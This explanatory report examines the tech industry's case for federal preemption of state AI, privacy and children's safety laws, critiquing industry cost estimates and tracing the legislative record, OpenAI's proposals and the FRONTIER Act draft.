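# The tech industry's case for one federal standard on AI, privacy and children's online safety

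## Who wants one federal standard, and what Congress has done so far

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence or consumer privacy, and its main federal law on children's online privacy dates from 1998. States have passed their own laws on all three subjects, so a company that operates nationwide has to follow whichever ones apply to it. Business groups call the result a "patchwork". Four of these groups (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice) want Congress to replace it with a single set of national rules, and so do AI companies such as OpenAI.

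Congress would do this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. "One federal standard" can mean very different things depending on which kind of preemption Congress chooses.

### Four kinds of preemption

A hypothetical law in State X requires every company that offers a chatbot to the public to report serious safety incidents to the state's attorney general within three days. Congress could deal with that law in at least four ways.

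- A ceiling is a federal rule that states may not exceed. Suppose Congress gives companies fifteen days to report and forbids states to ask for more. State X's three-day rule falls, and companies have fifteen days everywhere.
- A floor is a federal minimum that leaves more protective state laws in force. If the fifteen-day deadline is a floor, State X keeps its three days. A neighboring state that allowed thirty days, or had no rule at all, moves to fifteen.
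- Congress can also take over a whole field, here chatbot safety, and leave the states no room to legislate on it. State X loses its deadline, and would lose it even if it had copied the federal fifteen days word for word. It also loses chatbot rules on points the federal law never touches, such as a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.
- A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. If Congress writes no federal rules to go with it, State X cannot enforce its law for, say, ten years, and no other deadline applies. A company that has a serious incident doesn't have to report it to anyone.

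The industry groups are asking for something close to a ceiling. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* describes the same choice in the long-running debate over privacy, in which business groups and large technology companies sought uniform rules that would override stronger state protections. A floor would help them much less, because companies would still have to track every state that had gone further. Bills tend to mix these approaches. A sponsor can set a ceiling on one narrow matter and add savings clauses, which list the state laws that remain in force.

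All four need an act of Congress. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, while an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell agencies to withhold grants where Congress has given them that discretion, but the state's law stays in force until a court strikes it down or the state repeals it. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said in December 2025 that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Federal agencies can override state law only with power that Congress has given them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way where it conflicts with a federal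 regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority.

Legal pressure may affect state laws even before a court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending.

### The four groups

The US Chamber of Commerce, a general business federation, is the broadest of the four. Its members range from small firms to the largest corporations, though it does not publish a full list of them. It lobbies for national rules on both AI and privacy. When the White House released its AI proposals in March 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) applauded them as a way "to prevent a 50-state patchwork".

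TechNet, which describes itself as a national, bipartisan network of technology CEOs and senior executives, campaigns for a single federal privacy law and a single federal AI law. Its president, Linda Moore, publicly argues for preempting state laws on the grounds that conflicting state requirements threaten America's ability to compete globally.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group more than fifty years old, works on AI, privacy and children's online safety. It also opposes individual state bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes CCIA's campaign against a broad Connecticut AI bill. CCIA opposed the bill in committee in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but the governor signed it.

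NetChoice, which represents online businesses, is best known for suing states over laws on minors' use of social media, usually on free speech grounds. It also supports federal preemption of state AI laws.

Amazon, Google and Meta have each belonged to the technology groups TechNet, CCIA and NetChoice, so agreement among the three groups is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than it may look.

### How far the states have gone

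Counts of state AI legislation vary with what each counter treats as an AI bill. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the legislative tracker MultiState.ai, gives full-year totals. CCIA's chief economist published a separate count in November 2025. Two partial figures cover 2026. In March, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) quoted a count from the National Conference of State Legislatures' bill tracker. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted enacted laws at midyear for Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

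| Source of the count | Period | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2024 | 634 | 99 |
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 |
| CCIA, in Broadband Breakfast | 2025, as published in November | 1,134 | 131 |
| State legislatures' conference, in Free State Foundation | 2026, to March 20 | more than 800 | – |
| NYU center, in Tech Policy Press | 2026, to July 1 | – | 109 |

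On either count for 2025, only about 12% of the bills became law. Most failed and so created no requirements, although Moore said in December 2025 that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Over two years, the laws companies have to read number in the low hundreds, and many of those will not apply to any given company.

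States are still producing a lot of AI legislation. CCIA released its annual report on state AI law on December 1, 2026. Jones (2026) writes in the association's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, that AI bills came up in nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York were among the most active on safety rules. California passed several laws on chatbots and on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a real person's voice or likeness.

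Two kinds of AI law stand out, those on frontier models and those on chatbots. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, and legislators often define them by the computing power used to train them. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier model laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies their common subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside audits from 2028. Legislators have been more active on chatbots. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and at least a dozen became law. Many of these also deal with children's safety, so the state debates over AI and over minors online already overlap.

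The states are further along on privacy. Twenty-three had comprehensive consumer privacy laws as of November 13, 2026, according to CCIA (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*). Four of them (Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont) enacted their laws in 2026. *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (Salow 2026) put the total at 24 in June. The difference is probably Florida, which Salow includes although the main part of its law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

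Some of the state privacy laws already enacted are not yet in effect. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Alabama's on May 1, 2027, according to *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*, by the law firm Wiley. States are also amending older laws. Starting in January 2027, Delaware's will cover companies that handle the data of at least 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000.

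### The federal record since 2025

In the spring of 2025, Republicans made the first serious attempt at AI preemption by putting a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort, arguing that state rules would hold back the market. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

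House Republican leaders tried again in November, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this defense bill because Congress passes it every year. Trump backed the idea and, in nearly the same words as the industry groups, called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the proposal "a poison pill", and it also failed.

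When Congress would not act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money not meant for building networks, and committed the administration to drafting a national framework for Congress to enact. TechNet welcomed the order as "an important step", though Moore added that Congress needed to act too.

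The order did not stop states from regulating AI. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. States enacted slightly fewer AI laws from January 1 to July 1, 2026 than in the same period of 2025, but it's hard to know whether the order contributed to the decline.

The promised framework came on March 20, 2026. It is a list of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from a research center at Georgetown University, lists three areas that the White House wants to close to the states:

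- the development of AI models
- the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI
- the liability of developers when other people use their models to break the law

States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, along with zoning and control over their own use of AI.

CSET finds these categories broad. For example, it is unclear whether the second would stop a state from regulating AI in hiring or health care. CSET also infers that the administration would prefer Congress to bar states from regulating these areas and then not regulate them either. If so, the result for those three areas would resemble the fourth version of State X's story, with no end date.

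The White House also asked for some new federal rules. According to WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it wants Congress to require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, give parents control over privacy settings and screen time, and affirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to AI. This is an example of packaging, which means putting AI preemption in the same bill or deal as rules on privacy or children's safety. CSET suggests that the administration may be recognizing an issue with support in both parties, or that it may be using popular proposals to soften the preemption, though both could be true. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised the framework's urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

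Republicans were split on how much state law to displace. Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped block the earlier moratorium, released a draft bill that would override state AI laws only where they conflict with its protections. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July the same pair introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of the largest models. On November 19 its Democratic sponsor said its preemption clause would become a floor, meaning that states could set stricter rules.

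None of the proposals for a single federal standard has become law. As of November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast found that the main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. House members introduced a national privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April. The House passed the KIDS Act, a children's safety package, in June, but House passage alone does not change state law.

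The November 2026 elections have made a federal ceiling on state rules harder to pass. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026). Trump can still veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any AI bill will have to get past an administration that wants light regulation. So a federal AI law in the next two years probably has to be one that Democratic leaders will bring to a vote and Trump will sign. Bills still pending when the present Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

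## The argument that 50 sets of rules conflict and cost too much

Complaints about a patchwork usually combine three claims:

- State laws contradict one another, so a company cannot obey them all.
- A company can obey them all, but complying with so many is expensive.
- Companies follow the strictest state everywhere, so that state's legislators end up writing the rules for the whole country.

The claims have different remedies. If a few provisions conflict, Congress only has to fix those. High compliance costs are a reason for uniform rules, whether strict or lenient. Only the complaint about the strictest state requires a federal limit on how strict state laws can be, rather than a federal minimum.

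### Do state laws contradict one another?

The most detailed example comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on COPPA KOSA Markup* (2026), a letter to a House committee. Maryland limits the collection of sensitive data, such as race, religion or health. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 205, would have made companies guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company that wants to know whether its system disfavors a racial group usually needs to know people's race. The Chamber therefore argued that Maryland's law could leave companies without the data to check that they comply with Colorado's.

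The statutes conflict much less than this suggests, partly because they protect different people. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) defines a consumer as a Maryland resident, while the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), or SB 205, defines one as a Colorado resident. Maryland's law does not stop a company from testing a tenant-screening system on data about Coloradans.

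Maryland also exempts much of the relevant data. Its limits do not cover data about job applicants and employees, data that insurers collect for their business, or health information that federal law already protects. Lenders covered by federal financial privacy law are exempt too. Jobs, insurance, health care and lending were four of the main areas that SB 205 covered, and housing is probably the most important one left.

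The rest of the Chamber's argument has some merit. Maryland lets a company collect sensitive data only when this is "strictly necessary" to provide something the person has asked for, and it's doubtful that a bias test qualifies. The act has an exception for companies that test themselves for discrimination, but legislators attached it to a separate ban on discriminatory uses of data. A company that wanted a single national test might have to exclude Marylanders.

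Colorado did not demand the missing data, though. SB 205 required "reasonable care", and its impact assessments had to include only what a company knew or could reasonably find out. Under another clause, the act did not restrict a company's ability to comply with other state laws, although a company relying on that clause had to prove that it applied. So a company could have obeyed both states. It would still have faced a trade-off between privacy and testing for bias, and Congress would face the same trade-off if it wrote both rules.

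The example is also out of date. Maryland's act has applied to data processing only since April 1, 2026, according to CCIA's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024). SB 205 was due to take effect on June 30, but Colorado replaced it on May 14, so the two laws never applied together. The new law, SB26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main requirements, according to TechInformed, are technical documentation, consumer notices, record-keeping, and rights to correct data and obtain human review. EPIC objects that the new law removes many of the old testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reports. Those requirements were the source of the tension with Maryland's act.

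CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a different example at a conference on December 1, 2026. He pointed to laws that require age checks but restrict the personal information companies could use to carry them out, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Keith does not name the laws.

Maryland's privacy act shows how this kind of tension can arise within one state, in which case overriding the other 49 states' laws would not resolve it. The act bans targeted advertising to anyone a company knew or should have known was aged 13 to 17. Hinshaw's *Maryland Legislature Passes Comprehensive Data Privacy Bill*, a law firm's analysis, predicts that many companies will consider age checks because of the burden. Yet the act also limits companies to the personal data they reasonably need for the service.

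Under Maryland's definitions, data drawn from a photo or video counts as biometric only if a company generates it to identify a specific person. A face scan that only estimates someone's age therefore seems to be exempt from the strict limit on biometric data, though the general limit on collection still applies. Where a state requires companies to check ages and then delete the documents, they can do both, but they have less evidence to show a regulator later. The White House framework combines the same two demands, so a federal law based on it would need similar exceptions.

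Schruers also worries that states will define AI products differently. That seems a more realistic problem, because the same software could fall under one state's law and outside another's. This creates expense and uncertainty, but a cautious company could still comply with both laws.

An independent assessment found little contradiction between state AI laws as of September 2025. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) judged the threat of conflicting laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized". Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 were narrow, such as bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery in twenty-two states and the creation of bodies to study AI in sixteen. States have passed many more laws since then, including laws on frontier models,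 so the risk of conflict has probably grown.

### What many sets of rules would cost

Laws can be expensive to follow even when they don't contradict one another. A company has to work out which ones apply, compare their definitions and deadlines, and answer to several regulators. Schruers argues that this is hardest for small firms, and that some services may withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

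CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035, the largest figure in the debate. Wagener expects each state to keep passing two or three AI laws a year, each in conflict with other states' laws, but he does not name two existing laws that conflict.

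A small part of the $600 billion would come from cheaper contractors. The government spends roughly $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener takes it from CCIA's own research that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%:

15% × 20% × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

He gives no source for the 20%. The calculation also works only if an extra 20% of all the contractors' workers start using AI. If half of them already use it and that number grows by a fifth, only an extra 10% of all workers start using it, and the saving drops to $19.5 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the whole saving on to the government.

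The other $561 billion is tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. On the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of GDP, that comes to $659 billion in 2035. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so:

17.3% × $659 billion = $114 billion

Wagener repeats this for each year, starting with $8 billion in 2026, and adds up the ten results.

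Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, but Wagener uses its whole figure as the effect of preemption. In his calculation, the country gets all of AI's projected gain if Congress overrides the states and none of it otherwise. In his text, he claims only that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. He describes how the laws might slow adoption, through delayed products, smaller markets and legal risk, but he doesn't measure any of these effects.

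Even without preemption, the share of small businesses that said they used generative AI rose from 23% in 2023 to 58% in 2025, according to a Chamber survey described by TechInformed. If state laws nonetheless cost the country a tenth of AI's projected gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion over the decade. If they cost a hundredth, it would bring in less than $6 billion. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share of the gain that state laws would cost, which Wagener has in effect set at 100%.

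Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at $269 billion at most. Wagener also wrote that paper, using the same method with different inputs.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on contractors | $65 billion | $39 billion |
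| AI's effect on the economy | 0.4 points of extra growth a year | GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Extra GDP over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | about $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though Wagener had switched to a more cautious forecast of AI's effect on growth. In May he counted the extra growth as a flat $120 billion a year. In November he compounded the gains annually, which is more sensible but makes the total much larger. In both papers, he attributes AI's entire effect to preemption. S&P Global (2025) reported the $600 billion as the saving from a ten-year pause on state rules, without mentioning this assumption.

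The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 because of SB 205. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, started from that study and modeled the law's effects across the whole country. In one run of their model, small businesses' investment in AI slows by 0.17% and the country loses 92,000 jobs. In another, which uses the institute's projection of a 1% fall in productivity, the country loses up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. The GDP loss is about 0.15% of the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for that year.

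In both runs every state has the same rule, so the model contains no patchwork. It estimates what one strict law would cost if it applied everywhere, and a federal law with SB 205's requirements would cost just as much. The results therefore support lenient rules rather than uniform ones. Other states also did not adopt SB 205, and Crenshaw and Richards themselves mention that New Mexico and Virginia rejected similar bills.

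The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, citing a 2022 estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, says fifty state privacy laws "could cost the American economy $1 trillion over ten years", including $200 billion for small businesses. In its headline, ITIF describes the $1 trillion as the extra cost compared with a single federal law. That extra cost depends on how strict the state and federal laws are. If the federal law requires less of companies, part of the saving comes from weaker protection and would exist even if all fifty state laws were identical. The estimate also assumes that every state has a privacy law, but fewer than half do.

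Another much-quoted number comes from the Chamber's survey, for which the research firm Teneo questioned 3,870 American businesses with fewer than 250 employees in June 2025. According to TechInformed, 65% were concerned that a fragmented regulatory environment would drive up litigation and compliance costs. Crenshaw and Richards present the 65% as concern about conflicting state and local AI laws, while the Chamber's letter on children's privacy presents it as concern about out-of-state privacy laws. Two questions could have produced the same percentage, but it seems more likely that the Chamber has used one answer for both subjects. The 65% is the share of businesses that were concerned, and this survey did not measure their actual compliance costs either.

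Crenshaw and Richards write that California's new rules on algorithms, privacy and cybersecurity will cost the state's small businesses nearly $16,000 each a year, and that firms elsewhere will have to absorb similar costs to sell there. The $16,000 is probably an average for the minority of firms that the rules cover. If every small business in California paid that much, the total would be tens of billions of dollars a year. Crenshaw and Richards put the projected cost of the algorithm rule at just over half a billion dollars, and the other rules probably don't account for the difference.

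Their example of a coffee shop owner who hesitates to use AI across state lines is similarly weak, because some state laws exempt many small businesses. Maryland's privacy act applies only to businesses that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, excluding data used only for payments, or at least 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. SB 205 exempted most businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its requirements for risk programs and impact assessments, as long as they did not train the system on their own data. Mid-sized firms probably have the most to gain from uniform rules, because they are too big for the exemptions but lack large legal departments.

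All of these estimates come from groups that favor preemption or rely on their work. Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA's $600 billion estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Neither CCIA nor the Chamber counts the benefits of state laws to the people they protect, such as a tenant who gets a home because a landlord's software no longer screens her out unfairly. Without an estimate of those benefits, even an accurate compliance cost could not show whether a state law does more harm than good.

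### Does the strictest state rule the country?

Crenshaw and Richards write that nationwide businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". This is in tension with the complaint about cost, because a company that follows the strictest state's rules everywhere needs only one version of its product. A company that builds a separate version for each state pays for the extra work but avoids the strictest rules elsewhere. It can choose the cheaper option for each rule, so it never bears both costs in full.

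Whether a company can follow a state's rule only in that state depends on what the rule covers. A chatbot company can show a warning to users in one state and leave it out elsewhere. But a developer can't realistically train a different frontier model for each state, so a training rule set by a state as large as California could affect users everywhere.

Fu and Phillips-Robins set three conditions for Congress to step in against an outlier state's rule. The rule must be unusual, it must be bad, and it must have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Their model case is Vermont's 2014 law on labels for genetically modified food. Most experts saw no added risk in the food, and about half the states were considering similar measures. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal standard that overrode it. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought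 that SB 205 arguably met the first two conditions but not the third, since no other state had copied it.

Some critics of preemption answer that state AI laws are converging. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, argues that California, New York and Illinois are more likely to create a de facto national standard than a 50-state patchwork. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. One of his examples is weak, because the New York law he cites covers AI-generated performers in advertisements, while California's covers frontier models. The three states' frontier laws are better evidence of convergence, because they cover the same core subjects, apart from Illinois's audits. Chatbot and privacy laws show less sign of converging.

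If state laws converge, the claims that they conflict and cost too much become weaker, but the claim about the strictest state becomes stronger. If three states set the rules for every frontier developer, people in the other 47 live with rules their representatives never voted on. How much this matters depends on whether the rules are good, which is the second of Fu and Phillips-Robins's conditions.

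Alan Butler of EPIC told the December conference that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. States would then have little reason to go further, and companies would get something close to a common standard. Butler would leave courts to set aside state rules that directly conflict with the federal one, although this would not resolve conflicts between two states' rules. Schruers said on the same panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question is whether there is a harmonized national approach. Butler's plan should appeal to companies that want only uniformity, but it will not appeal to those that also want lighter rules.

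### Interstate commerce and the precedents

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also argues from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several states". It notes that James Madison defended this power as a cure for the economic disorder of the 1780s, when the states had only a weak union. The Chamber sees online services as a natural subject for national rules because they regularly cross state lines. It lists earlier laws in which Congress overrode the states, including those on vehicle safety, trucking prices, and airline routes and fares.

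This shows that Congress has the power to set national rules for AI and privacy, but not that it should. The letter calls the power "exclusive", which overstates it, because states regulate many businesses that sell across their borders.

Fu and Phillips-Robins report that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. This may limit its power to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have overridden those laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law. In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) argues that this strained the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Hung prefers that Congress set baselines and leave states room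 to experiment.

The precedents mostly came with substantial federal rules:

- **Aviation.** After a series of fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 and put the nation's airspace under one set of federal rules.
- **Vehicle emissions.** Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state rules in 1967, but let California seek permission to keep its own. Carmakers learned to live with two standards.
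- **Food labels.** Manufacturers asked for preemption when states began to consider a range of labeling bills in the late 1980s. They got it along with tough federal rules, which states could enforce but not change.

The tech industry's best precedent is airline deregulation. In 1978 Congress cut back its own regulation of airlines and barred states from regulating their rates, routes and services. So Congress has, at least once, deliberately left a gap in regulation and stopped states from filling it. But it was leaving prices to competition, and it kept federal safety rules in place. A company that wants the same treatment for AI safety or children's privacy has to explain why competition would protect people as well as it holds down fares.

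Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for national rules is strongest for the development of large models, because the market is national, fixed costs are high and few states have the necessary expertise. They suggest that national rules start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and that uses of AI in areas such as housing and insurance be left largely to the states. They also warn supporters of preemption that a single regulator can become a bottleneck. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration each apply one set of rules to the whole country, and critics have long accused both of slowing innovation.

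## What AI companies ask for, what they offer, and how they campaign for it

OpenAI first asked for preemption on March 13, 2025, when Lehane (2025), then its vice president for global affairs, sent proposals for an AI Action Plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The proposals did not ask for a national regulator. Their section on preemption describes an exchange between the government and AI companies.

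### OpenAI's first offer

Companies would give the government access to their models and share what they were learning about risks and capabilities. They would do this through a single federal "front door", overseen by the Commerce Department, on "a purely voluntary and optional basis". In return they would get:

- liability protection, including relief from state laws on frontier model security
- classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks and espionage
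- an easier route to government contracts
- safeguards for any company information they shared

The one state measure Lehane named was California's SB 1047, a frontier safety bill that the governor had vetoed the previous September.

Lehane's offer would have placed no binding federal duties on companies, such as testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident. For companies that took part, it would have been close to a moratorium, with no end date, on the state laws it covered.

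Lehane objected to 781 state AI bills, but he specifically asked to override only those on frontier model security. That would have left most bills on deepfakes or AI in hiring unaffected. He also did not list privacy or children's safety laws among those to preempt, so OpenAI was asking for less than the trade groups that want national rules on AI, privacy and children's safety.

In a footnote, Lehane conceded that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could therefore set up the voluntary partnership, but it could not grant preemption, the main thing companies would get in return.

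### The argument from competition with China

Lehane's main reason for overriding state laws was competition with China. He wrote that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies gain because their rivals face stricter rules. States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, so American companies would bear the compliance costs and might also have less or worse training data. Lehane cited R1, a freely available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

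He is probably right about enforcement. California can collect a fine from a company in San Francisco much more easily than from one in Hangzhou, and no state can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But federal regulators would have much the same trouble, so his argument mostly supports light rules at every level of government and gives little reason to prefer federal rules to state ones.

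The federal government has some tools that states lack, such as trade restrictions. It can also refuse to use a product, and OpenAI has since proposed that it do so for frontier systems that have not gone through a recognized safety evaluation.

The size of the burden also matters, but Lehane claimed only that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements". His example was a bill that never took effect.

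### What OpenAI accepts now

By June 2, 2026, OpenAI was offering much more. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asks Congress to build on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It calls this "reverse federalism": states work out a common approach first, and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. Developers of frontier models would have to:

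- assess severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and loss of human control, and put safeguards in place
- publish their safety frameworks and reports on how they apply them
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report critical safety incidents
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft
- protect employees who report serious safety problems

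OpenAI also wants developers to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. Lehane asked for liability protection in 2025, but the company now opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

These duties weaken the argument about competition with China. If American companies can follow them as federal law and still compete, the same duties in state law can't be much of a threat to the American lead. Companies would still bear the cost of following several versions at once, but that cost is smaller when the versions are as similar as OpenAI says they are.

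The main federal body would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center in the Commerce Department. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

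The quality of the evaluation therefore depends on CAISI's budget. If Congress passed the law but then underfunded the center, companies could wait out the test. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quotes another objection, that it is unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests a model is too dangerous to release.

In exchange, Congress would override state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", presumably including the three laws OpenAI praises. States would keep authority over youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. OpenAI wants preemption once the federal framework is "in place", but CAISI's mandatory evaluations would start only when the agency was ready to conduct them, so state laws could be overridden before the evaluations began.

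Six weeks later, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) suggested that companies could manage for a while without preemption. Lehane still preferred a federal law, but wrote that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. He warned them against adding further provisions and against taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews. He was asking states to stop at roughly the level that California, New York and Illinois have reached, which would give OpenAI some of the benefits of a ceiling without an act of Congress.

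### Other companies

Microsoft supported the 2025 moratorium. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Microsoft and Meta are also on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*, along with the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and NetChoice. The list also covers support for Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. Backers of both proposals want relief from federal as well as state rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and CCIA are not on the list.

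Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead opposed federal efforts to preempt state AI laws in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards, and that preemption could weaken oversight. The main federal effort that year was a moratorium with no federal safety rules attached, so opposing it did not commit Anthropic to opposing every federal standard. By October 2026, the company itself faced criticism over a federal proposal, Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

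### The FRONTIER Act as a test of the exchange

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to turn this kind of exchange into law. Two days after OpenAI published its blueprint, they released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", such as a requirement that companies test models before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

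In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data.

Industry groups liked the draft's preemption of state laws more than the duties it would impose. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology firms, praised the draft. TechNet hoped it would advance the debate on national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". But Patrick Hedger of NetChoice complained that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk. Lehane of OpenAI was more positive, calling the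 draft "a productive step forward".

Critics thought states were giving up too much. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

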